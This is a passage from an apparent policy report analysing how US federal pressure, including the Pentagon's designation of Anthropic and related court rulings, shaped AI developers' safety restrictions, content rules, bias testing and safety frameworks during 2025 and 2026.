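| Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | Blocked by the California court |
| Designation under the 2010 law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Set aside by the California court |
| Designation under the 2018 law | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Upheld, with Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending in November |

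The government needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, so Anthropic's victory over the first one has little practical effect there. Military contractors may still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, though some might choose not to. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

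Civilian agencies may use Claude, but Lin's ruling does not require them to. Several dropped it within hours of Trump's post, including GSA, which had offered it to agencies through its own AI service. NASA had begun using Mythos by the spring, according to news reports Lin cited, and government lawyers argued in the summer that Anthropic's federal contracts were still in place. Some use outside the Pentagon has therefore continued, though an agency that wants to avoid trouble with the White House can quietly choose another model.

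Neither case is over. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. These cases are weak evidence for the prediction, because Morse chose them for their outcome and the full court turns down most such requests.

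### What a developer may still say and refuse

A developer can still criticize the government's plans for AI, even while negotiating with it. Lin held that the First Amendment protects such criticism, and the D.C. Circuit did not hold otherwise. The majority found that Anthropic was not excluded for its opinions, which implies that excluding it for them would have been improper. But a company that wants this protection has to prove why officials acted. Anthropic could do so in California largely because Trump and Hegseth had announced their reasons on social media. More careful officials could exclude the next company with a memo about operational risk, and that company would have much less evidence to show a judge.

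A developer can also refuse a contract term. No court has ordered Anthropic to supply Claude for surveillance or weapons, and Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Before September, a developer that refused could expect to lose the contract it was negotiating. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it can now also lose the chance to sell to the military through anyone else, even if it has been entirely open about its restrictions.

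The ruling may affect more than usage restrictions. If a company "denies" the use of its product by declining to allow something, a model that refuses a request could fit the definition as easily as a contract that forbids a use. The majority cited restrictions built into Claude. An official at the Pentagon or a civilian agency could therefore try to apply the 2018 law to a developer's misuse safeguards. Only the D.C. Circuit hears these cases, so its reading applies nationwide unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it.

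A developer that wants to keep its limits and its military customers can lower the risk in a few ways. It can write the limits to follow existing law, as OpenAI partly did. It can supply the military with a separate model that has fewer built-in refusals, as Anthropic already had. Or it can decline military work before the Pentagon depends on its product. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude, but the military was already using it in operations.

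## What keeping a safety restriction costs and earns a developer

Anthropic kept two usage restrictions and lost its place as a Pentagon supplier. Other developers deciding whether to keep a restriction must weigh that risk against what the restriction earns them. Anthropic's court filings and IPO prospectus contain enough figures for a rough estimate, although some of the most important numbers are guesses.

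### The incentive as an inequality

A purely self-interested developer keeps a restriction if

B > C + q × F

- B is what the restriction earns from customers, staff and investors, plus the harm to itself that the developer avoids.
- C is the cost of keeping the restriction even if nobody punishes the developer. It includes staff time, paperwork and the sales lost to customers who want a product without the restriction.
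- q is the chance that the federal government punishes the developer because of the restriction.
- F is what the developer loses if that happens, beyond the sales already counted in C.

Companies had a reason to keep their 2023 promises because breaking them would have damaged their reputations. Avoiding that damage is part of B.

A lost contract counts toward C, because the government can choose its suppliers and a developer that refuses a contract term should expect to lose the contract. F covers anything beyond that, such as a ban on using the developer's model in other companies' military products.

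Only punishment caused by the restriction should count toward q. If officials would have acted against the developer anyway, dropping the restriction would not protect it. The two courts that heard Anthropic's case disagreed about whether its refusal of the contract term was the real cause of its punishment. In her ruling, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California read a government filing as conceding that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the term on February 27. Officials had written that they feared the company might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. If Lin is right, accepting the term on the last day would have gained Anthropic very little.

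### If only Pentagon work is at risk

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.585 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, so the agreement could have added about 2%. OpenAI had an award of the same size, but its 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so the award was worth less than 1% of revenue per year.

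Anthropic then grew so fast that the Pentagon contract became almost negligible. The company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and nine months of the contract would have been worth about 0.2% of that.

But the company expected to lose more than this one contract. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the estimates Anthropic's executives gave the courts in March. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue was at risk from Defense Department work alone. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of public sector business, predicted an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts.

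Suppose Anthropic would lose $100 million by refusing the term and another $200 million if the Pentagon also excluded the company. If the chance of exclusion is 50%, the restriction's expected cost is $100 million + 0.5 × $200 million, or $200 million.

### If defense contractors leave too

Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic threatened much more of its revenue. Rao estimated that the company could lose 50–100% of what it earned from defense contractors and other customers that depend on the Pentagon. He thought the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue across the whole business by "multiple billions of dollars". He adjusted this figure for how likely each customer was to interpret the ban as broadly as possible, so it depended partly on how cautious customers' lawyers were.

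If F is $3 billion and the other numbers stay the same, the restriction costs $1.6 billion, eight times as much as before:

| Term | Pentagon work only | Contractors leave too | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | $100 million | $100 million | Half the maximum value of the two-year agreement |
| q | 50% | 50% | Guess |
| F | $200 million | $3 billion | Guesses consistent with Rao's estimates |
| C + q × F | $200 million | $1.6 billion | Calculated from the rows above |

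B is even harder to estimate. Another guess is that 2% of the developer's revenue depends on the restriction, which would be about $665 million of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. This would cover the cost in the Pentagon-only case even if punishment were certain. If contractors leave too, the restriction is worth keeping only if the chance of punishment is below about 19%. The decision therefore depends most on whether the loss spreads to contractors.

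Whether a 2% revenue gain would offset the loss also depends on the developer's size. On Anthropic's 2025 revenue, the gain would have been $92 million, less than the Pentagon contract alone. On OpenAI's, it would have been $261 million, enough to cover the $200 million contract but far short of $1.6 billion. As a developer grows, it can more easily afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. Growth protects it less from a ban on contractors buying from it, because its sales to them probably grow too.

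Rao's estimates deserve some skepticism because Anthropic was using them to seek an emergency injunction. Anthropic's later revenue is a poor test of them because Lin blocked the ban within four weeks.

Some of the damage to Anthropic went beyond what the ban required, because customers can also leave out of nervousness. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, described a partner that replaced Claude with a rival model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, costing Anthropic more than $100 million in anticipated business. The dispute also disrupted talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million. One financial technology customer cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million and cited the "situation" with the Pentagon. More than 100 business customers wrote to ask what the dispute meant for them. The disrupted talks may resume, so these figures cannot simply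 be added up as losses.

Because of the court rulings, a developer that refuses a contract term in December 2026 has more reason than before to fear exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, and somewhat less to fear a wider ban on contractors.

### What the refusal earned

Consumers seem to have reacted well. On February 28, the day after Trump's order, Claude reached first place in Apple's US ranking of free apps, ahead of ChatGPT. Barbara Booth wrote in an article carried by LightSource that the dispute had helped Anthropic's brand with consumers. The timing supports this, though Anthropic had also advertised during the Super Bowl three weeks earlier, promising to keep Claude free of ads. The money at stake is also limited, because subscriptions brought in only 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and people who download a free app need not subscribe.

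Anthropic's total revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. By May, its revenue was running at an annual rate of $47 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Advances in coding and cybersecurity, which another Fortune article (2026) credited with attracting business customers, explain this growth more simply than the refusal does. When growth slowed in the third quarter, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown partly to Anthropic's models having fallen behind in practical quality. Nobody could detect a 2% gain or loss from the refusal amid swings this large.

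Rao warned that the government's actions would raise Anthropic's cost of borrowing and selling shares, and some investors contacted the company with concerns. On February 12, two weeks before the refusal, Anthropic had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. On May 28 it announced another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which exceeded OpenAI's for the first time. The dispute evidently did not deter enough investors to prevent the second round.

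Investors were probably paying for Anthropic's growth and tolerating its two military restrictions, so the higher valuation doesn't show that they like safety measures. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical commentary on Anthropic, points out that the company's valuation kept rising after SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut its score from 2.2 to 1.9 in 2024 and to 1.7 in 2025. Anthropic also removed a commitment in its safety framework to pause development on February 24, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline.

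There is less evidence about staff. In a brief cited by Lin, 38 people who work at major AI companies argued that the government's actions would "chill" professional debate about the technology's risks. That shows some support in the industry, but signing a brief is a much smaller step for an employee than changing jobs, and figures on hiring and resignations would be better evidence. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A company that recruits people by appealing to such a purpose could expect to lose some of them if it dropped the limits.

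B also includes avoided harm, but a self-interested developer counts only harm to itself. For example, a fatal mistake by an autonomous weapon running on Claude could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Anthropic has warned investors that catastrophic liabilities could exceed its insurance.

Anthropic could keep a restriction even if it fails the test above. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its duty as a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects. Its founders will also hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders after the sale of shares, so outside investors would struggle to make it drop the restriction.

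### Permits, export controls and state laws

A federal favor changes a developer's reasons for keeping a safety restriction only if officials make the favor depend on that restriction. Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centers on the same day as his order against "woke AI". Anthropic has agreed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing over many years, so slow permits could be very expensive. But faster permits help every developer, whatever restrictions it keeps, so they aren't a means of pressure unless agencies start treating one company's projects differently from another's.

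Relief from state law also goes to every developer, but it could reduce the benefit of keeping a restriction. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can get into legal trouble for ignoring its own safety framework, which is one reason to follow it. If the administration persuaded Congress or the courts to override the law, every developer in the state would lose that reason.

Officials can aim export controls at one company's product. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing the security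 concerns.

Anthropic was then earning about $127 million a day. If the two models brought in a tenth of that and no customers switched to its other models, two weeks offline would have cost it nearly $180 million. Both assumptions are guesses, and some customers would surely have switched, which would have reduced the loss. Even so, a short export restriction could cost as much as the Pentagon agreement was worth in a year.

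Officials said they were concerned about what the models could do in the wrong hands, and a developer with no usage restrictions could have faced the same order. It would therefore be wrong to count all of this loss as a penalty for keeping safety measures. Export controls count toward q × F only if a dispute over a restriction makes officials more likely to impose them or slower to lift them. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst quoted in Fortune (2026), thought the order would have a "chilling effect" on research and might make OpenAI hesitate to release its next model.

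Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the prospectus Anthropic published in October listed several other risks, including selective enforcement, worse treatment of its staff in visa decisions, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. Companies put nearly every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list does not show that any of these is likely. But the government could take most of these actions against a developer that had never sold it anything. Anthropic nevertheless told investors that it expected to continue its political advocacy.

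### The balance for each kind of measure

The Pentagon example concerns usage restrictions. Federal policy has affected the other kinds of safety measure quite differently:

| Measure | Change in cost since January 2025 | Possible federal reward | Likely effect on the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content rules | Higher for a deliberate political slant, because of contract terms and officials' accusations | Easier sales to agencies for a model that gives balanced answers | Weaker for one-sided rules, stronger for balanced ones |
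| Misuse safeguards | Mostly unchanged for public products, but possibly higher for models sold to the military since the D.C. Circuit's ruling | Fewer objections from officials to releasing a powerful model | Somewhat stronger for public products, uncertain for military ones |
| Usage restrictions | Much higher if they limit what the military may do, mostly unchanged for other customers | None apparent | Weaker for military uses, little changed elsewhere |
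| Severe-risk testing | Some political cost for companies that warned of severe risks in 2025, and up to 30 days' early access for the government since 2026 | Better relations with officials and less pressure for binding rules | Somewhat stronger since the spring of 2026 |

The rewards for severe-risk testing are the most recent change. In May 2026, people at leading AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House's plans for testing. According to *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, the companies saw this partly as a way to avoid "more draconian steps". A developer without a testing program would find it harder to take part. However, this rewards testing and sharing the results, and gives a developer less reason to delay a release because of them.

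Usage restrictions can also cost a developer revenue from customers other than the government. Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. That is more than 20 times what the Pentagon agreement could have paid over the same period. Some of these customers were presumably breaking terms unrelated to safety, and some would stay and comply if Anthropic enforced its rules. But a developer that relaxed its restrictions for financial reasons would have more to gain from its ordinary customers than from the Pentagon.

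### Whether federal sales are too small to matter

Government agency contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). A company in that position could give up the government as a customer. If government contracts are all that a developer as large as Anthropic or OpenAI stands to lose, federal pressure probably does little to change its behavior.

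The usual reply is that punishing one company in public deters the others. Suppose the example raises another developer's estimate of q, the probability that contractors would have to leave, from 1% to 10%, and that the developer would lose $3 billion if they did. The expected cost of keeping its restriction rises from $30 million to $300 million, although nobody has threatened the developer. The government can raise this expected cost for many developers at once by punishing only one.

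There is some evidence of such fear. Trade groups for government contractors told Lin that the actions against Anthropic had left "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen", and that their members worried about similar treatment without any findings or process. CCIA warned that the D.C. Circuit had turned a law against foreign espionage into a "potentially coercive mechanism". At a hearing in March, Anthropic's lawyer asked the government to promise not to retaliate further before the next hearing. James Harlow of the Justice Department replied, "I'm not prepared to offer any commitments on that issue" (Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*).

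The evidence that the example changed rivals' decisions is weaker. xAI and OpenAI had accepted versions of the "all lawful uses" term by the day of the ban. Google's reported agreement in April fits the deterrence argument better, but the company may simply have wanted the business.

Rivals could also take some encouragement from what happened next, because a developer with as much money as Anthropic and a model that officials want can reasonably hope to outlast a punishment. Within about two months of the ban, the White House was working on guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's new models. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May, and Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in cash on hand in October.

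Most developers are less able than Anthropic to absorb the loss of customers over a safety restriction. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year, 40% of it from defense contractors. If they all left, it would lose $40 million a year and might not be able to raise its next round of funding. Such a company has good reason to drop a restriction that Anthropic could afford to keep.

Deterrence is probably strongest for restrictions a developer has not yet announced. Anthropic had publicly defended its two limits, so abandoning them would have damaged its reputation somewhat. A company that leaves a similar limit out of its first military contract has no public promise to break, and its customers and staff may never know it considered one.

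## What developers changed, and how much federal pressure explains

A developer that followed its financial incentives after January 2025 would have dropped any one-sided content rules, kept its safeguards against weapons and hacking, and thought hard before restricting military customers. The big developers changed their policies roughly this way. But they also had users who complained about refusals, rivals to keep up with, and plans made before Trump returned to office, any of which could have led to the same changes.

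Timing can rule out some explanations, because a policy published in 2024 was not a response to a speech in 2025. Companies' stated reasons are weaker evidence, since few would admit to appeasing a government. If pressure works mainly through federal contracts, companies with more federal business should have changed more.

### OpenAI's rules for political subjects

On February 12, 2025, the day after Vance spoke in Paris, OpenAI announced a major revision of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). The new version ran to 63 pages, up from about 10, according to TechYes' *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics*. In the revision, OpenAI embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that people should be able to explore and debate any subject with AI "without arbitrary restrictions". Under the new version,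 ChatGPT should answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully and without promoting an agenda, but it should still never give detailed instructions for building a bomb.

OpenAI can't have written the 63-page document overnight in response to Vance, but it had known since November that Trump would be president. Brundage had not yet read the whole document but suspected that its timing and framing involved some "trying to impress the new administration", according to a post quoted in Techedt's *OpenAI moves to loosen ChatGPT restrictions*. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company was appeasing Trump and cited its "long-held belief in giving users more control", according to Kowatek's *OpenAI tries to ‘uncensor’ ChatGPT*.

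The record partly supports the denial. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from May 2024, already lists "assume an objective point of view" and "don't try to change anyone's mind" among the model's default behaviors. Before the February revision, OpenAI also ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behavior and proposed rules, and it said these studies influenced some of the changes. Federal pressure may have hastened the revision or affected how OpenAI presented it, but the company had chosen the basic policy while Biden was president.

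One goal in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* is to maintain the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. That gives OpenAI a stated reason to care what officials think, but it would be a reason to avoid angering officials of either party.

Trump's July order required something close to the policy OpenAI had published five months earlier, which asked models to be objective by default and left users free to request any perspective. OpenAI therefore needed little new policy to comply, though its models' actual answers did not necessarily do so.

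OpenAI revised the Spec again on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company reorganized it around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped most of the detailed style rules but kept objectivity as a strong default. A user can ask the model to take a side, but the model should not take one just to please the user.

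This last rule addresses the sycophancy that Törnberg and Schimmel measured in political tests. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) connects the rule with growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users, which seems to explain it better than politics does. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives a technical reason for the revision as a whole: as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

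Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that the red lines were unchanged and the two versions were similar overall. One change lets users override the rule on controlling a model's side effects, which they could not do before. That rule covers what a model does while carrying out a task and has nothing to do with political slant. The 2026 revision therefore contains little that federal pressure would explain.

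### Meta's claims about Llama 4

Meta addressed political bias more bluntly when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. In its announcement, quoted in 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right*, the company wrote that leading LLMs "historically have leaned left" on debated political and social topics. Meta blamed the training data available on the internet. It also reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on such topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, according to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025).

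Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Axios that refusals are an important part of making a model usable for many people, and wondered why Meta would advertise having fewer. Meta may have been advertising partly to officials. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Its Latest AI Model Is Less Woke* describes Mark Zuckerberg as working hard to win favor with the administration. Meta needed goodwill in Washington because the Federal Trade Commission was about to take it to trial in an antitrust case that could have forced it to sell Instagram and WhatsApp.

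Meta also had a commercial reason to make the change. In the Stanford study that Harrison described, more users trusted answers from models told to be neutral. Users can also easily switch to another chatbot when one refuses a request.

Federal pressure probably explains why Meta singled out left-leaning bias in its announcement, since the company could have advertised a more balanced model without naming a side. Federal pressure is less likely to explain the drop in refusals, which would have helped Meta compete under any president.

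### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested themselves

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) each report a large test of political bias. Both were published in the autumn of 2025, after Trump signed the order against "woke AI" and before OMB told agencies how to apply it.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
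|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, covering 100 topics from five political positions each | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, each pair written from opposing positions |
| Scoring | From 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased | Percentages for even-handedness, mention of opposing views, and refusals |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Models | Four of OpenAI's own | Two of Anthropic's own and four from rivals |
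| Main result | GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than older models | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% even-handed, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |

OpenAI's prompts ranged from neutral to angry. Those on immigration, for example, included a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, and another that began "Our country is being invaded". The grader checked responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a valid reason.

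The older models' worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. OpenAI's models stayed nearly objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Strongly worded liberal prompts had the largest effect.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because people mostly ask about things other than politics. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, a rate of 0.01% across all responses would mean 10% of the political ones were biased.

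Anthropic's test uses many prompt pairs of the kind that OMB later suggested to agencies. The prompts include requests for essays, stories and jokes, as well as questions about evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness.

Both companies graded their own models, and OpenAI used one of the models under test as the grader. Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt it had recently updated to call for even-handed answers, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini with no system prompt. This may have helped Claude in the comparison with GPT-5, though Gemini still came first.

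Anthropic did more to check its grader. GPT-5's grades for even-handedness matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's in about 92% of individual cases, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar test. This is reassuring, but the models could share a bias, especially if most of them lean the same way. Anthropic also published its prompts and grading instructions, which is more useful because critics can run the test themselves.

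Llama 4's results depended heavily on the test. Meta had advertised a refusal rate below 2%, but Llama 4 refused 9% of Anthropic's requests, the most of any model tested. The two companies used different requests, and a model may discuss abortion readily but decline to write a one-sided essay about it. The grader mattered too. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 graded answers to 250 prompts as a check, it disagreed with the original grader most about Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted polite answers that didn't do what the user had asked.

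Nor did these tests show that the slant had gone. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 still leaned left in *The Washington Post*'s test in June 2026.

Neither company mentioned Trump's order in its post, and both had started this work before he signed it. Eight days before the order, OpenAI announced in *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) that it was developing new bias tests after months of feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum. Anthropic had trained its models since early 2024 to discuss politics without taking sides, and had reported a bias assessment for each new model since February 2025.

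The order therefore didn't create either program, though the earlier speeches and orders may have encouraged OpenAI's. Pressure better explains what the companies published, and when. Anthropic published its comparison with its rivals three weeks after Amodei publicly answered Sacks's charge of "woke AI". Vendors also had reason to expect that agencies would soon ask for evidence of neutrality, and a published test is easy to provide.

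### What happened to refusals

Developers also loosened some rules outside politics. In March 2025 OpenAI relaxed its policies on the images ChatGPT could make. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behavior, said it was moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to preventing real-world harm (Willison, 2025, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*). She argued that employees of AI companies should not decide what other people may create.

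Vance's supporters could have made the same argument about gatekeepers, but user complaints are enough to explain OpenAI's change. Image generators attract many ordinary users, who get annoyed when a model refuses a harmless picture. Google conceded in 2024 that Gemini was refusing innocent prompts, when nobody in the federal government was pressing it to fix that. The political climate did make OpenAI's change less risky.

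It is hard to say how far refusals fell across the industry. Of the companies discussed here, only Meta published a before-and-after figure for political topics. Anthropic's test covers only late 2025, when refusal rates were 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and almost zero for Grok 4. OpenAI reported that political refusals were rare in its test. Each company used different requests, so these numbers can't be combined into a trend.

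### Safeguards against weapons and hacking

Protections against dangerous uses mostly became stricter. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping people make biological and chemical weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold in its safety framework. OpenAI took a similar step for biology with ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies acted before the White House published its AI Action Plan, while officials were still criticizing AI safety in general terms. Both were following their own safety frameworks as their models became more capable.

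In 2026 federal pressure became a reason to tighten safeguards. The Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, then lifted the restrictions after weeks of talks during which the company created additional cybersecurity safeguards. Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (2026) reports both this and similar talks at OpenAI, which had limited its new GPT-5.6 models to selected partners under pressure from the administration. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9 after officials gave their approval.

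Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" during these discussions but did not describe them. Some may have concerned who got access rather than what the models would refuse.

These are the clearest cases of federal pressure changing what a developer did. Officials had kept products off the market or limited their release, the companies made changes, and the products went on sale. Anthropic might have improved its safeguards anyway, but probably not on that schedule. The pressure was also the opposite of what Vance's speech called for, since it rewarded companies for making their models less willing to help with hacking.

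Usage restrictions changed less, except those affecting the military. The Pentagon made "any lawful use" a condition of its AI contracts, which largely explains why xAI and OpenAI accepted versions of the term, though both also wanted the business. OpenAI's policy still banned using its models for political campaigns and lobbying in April 2025. A ban on campaign use restricts political speech more directly than a limit on autonomous weapons does, so the censorship argument does little to explain which restrictions came under pressure.

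### OpenAI's safety framework

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The company now tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity abilities, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model with "High" ability in one of these areas could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" ability could open new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development.

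Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, noted that OpenAI had promised not to release a model with more than "medium" risk. That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the change is smaller than it sounds. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the company no longer required safety tests for fine-tuned versions of its models, but he was glad to see the framework updated at all.

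The change with the most obvious political relevance was OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework. The company would no longer test models before release for their ability to manipulate people, for example to swing an election. It would rely instead on its Model Spec, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Persuasion was the part of the framework most likely to annoy officials, because they had spent months attacking efforts to police misinformation.

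OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives nonpolitical reasons for not tracking persuasion. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, and it concluded that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An outside safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that the decision seemed reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was just "chasing revenues".

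Two other facts count against a political explanation. OpenAI also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons, moving them to a list of subjects for further research, and nobody regards nuclear safety as censorship. At about the same time, a draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI made testing for disinformation risks voluntary, although European officials had no wish to please Trump. Federal pressure may have made OpenAI's decision on persuasion easier, but the decision can be explained without it.

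OpenAI later took up the subject again for legal reasons. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's law and the EU's code, covers "harmful manipulation" along with hacking and weapons. Binding rules from California and the EU therefore had some effect despite federal speeches.

The revised framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

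Suppose OpenAI's filters have to stop 95% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 60%. OpenAI could lower its requirement to 80% if it judged that the overall risk would barely rise, but it could not go down to 60%. If each developer had a similar clause, one careless release could lower everyone's requirements somewhat, though developers that kept their promise would stay above the rival's level.

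Competition explains this clause better than politics does, since the clause depends entirely on what other developers do. The critic Gary Marcus said that competitive pressure, not safety, "really governs their decisions". OpenAI's stated reasons also suggest competition, since they include more frequent releases and a growing number of companies with advanced models. The day before it published the framework, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

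### Anthropic's pause commitment and its delay

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise in its safety framework to stop developing more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead. When Anthropic announced the revised framework, it added that the strictest requirements were hard for a company to meet alone, and that the federal government had come to favor competitiveness and growth over safety.

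February 24 was also the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, but the promise to pause was not part of that dispute. If Anthropic had been trying to appease Hegseth, it probably wouldn't have dropped a promise he hadn't asked it to drop and then refused his demands two days later. Anthropic had presumably also been working on the new framework for some time.

The federal turn probably contributed indirectly. When Anthropic made its promise in 2023, the White House was describing voluntary commitments as a bridge to government action. A developer that expects a law to bind its rivals soon risks less by going first. If no law is coming, a developer that pauses alone could lose customers for years while other companies build the same dangerous models. So the administration's opposition to regulation made the promise harder to keep, even without anyone threatening Anthropic over it. Competition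 was still the main reason, since without rivals the lack of a law would have mattered much less.

Nine months later, Anthropic delayed training its next model anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company would wait at least six weeks, until January, so that it could improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

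The kind of federal pressure that began in 2025 cannot explain this delay. Officials had attacked Anthropic for exaggerating AI's dangers, and the June 2026 order requested early access to developers' models, not slower training. Competition can't explain it either, because the delay gave rivals six weeks to catch up. Amodei's stated reasons may be true. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and an accident with a new model would have hurt the sale, though investors might dislike a late product too.

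Both decisions are consistent with Anthropic wanting to choose for itself when to slow down. Outsiders could hold the company to its old promise, but the delay lasts only as long as its leaders want.

### Whether federal customers made the difference

The companies with the biggest federal contracts did not change the most, as they would have been expected to if contracts had driven the changes. Meta made the most openly political statement about bias in April 2025, but it was not among the four companies that received Pentagon awards that summer. OpenAI did receive an award, but it had announced its embrace of intellectual freedom four months earlier.

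Companies' exposure to other federal powers fits the pattern somewhat better. Meta faced an antitrust trial, and Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened safeguards or staggered a release when officials could keep their models from customers. But this comparison is weak evidence because it covers only five companies, which also differ in their products, leaders and political connections.

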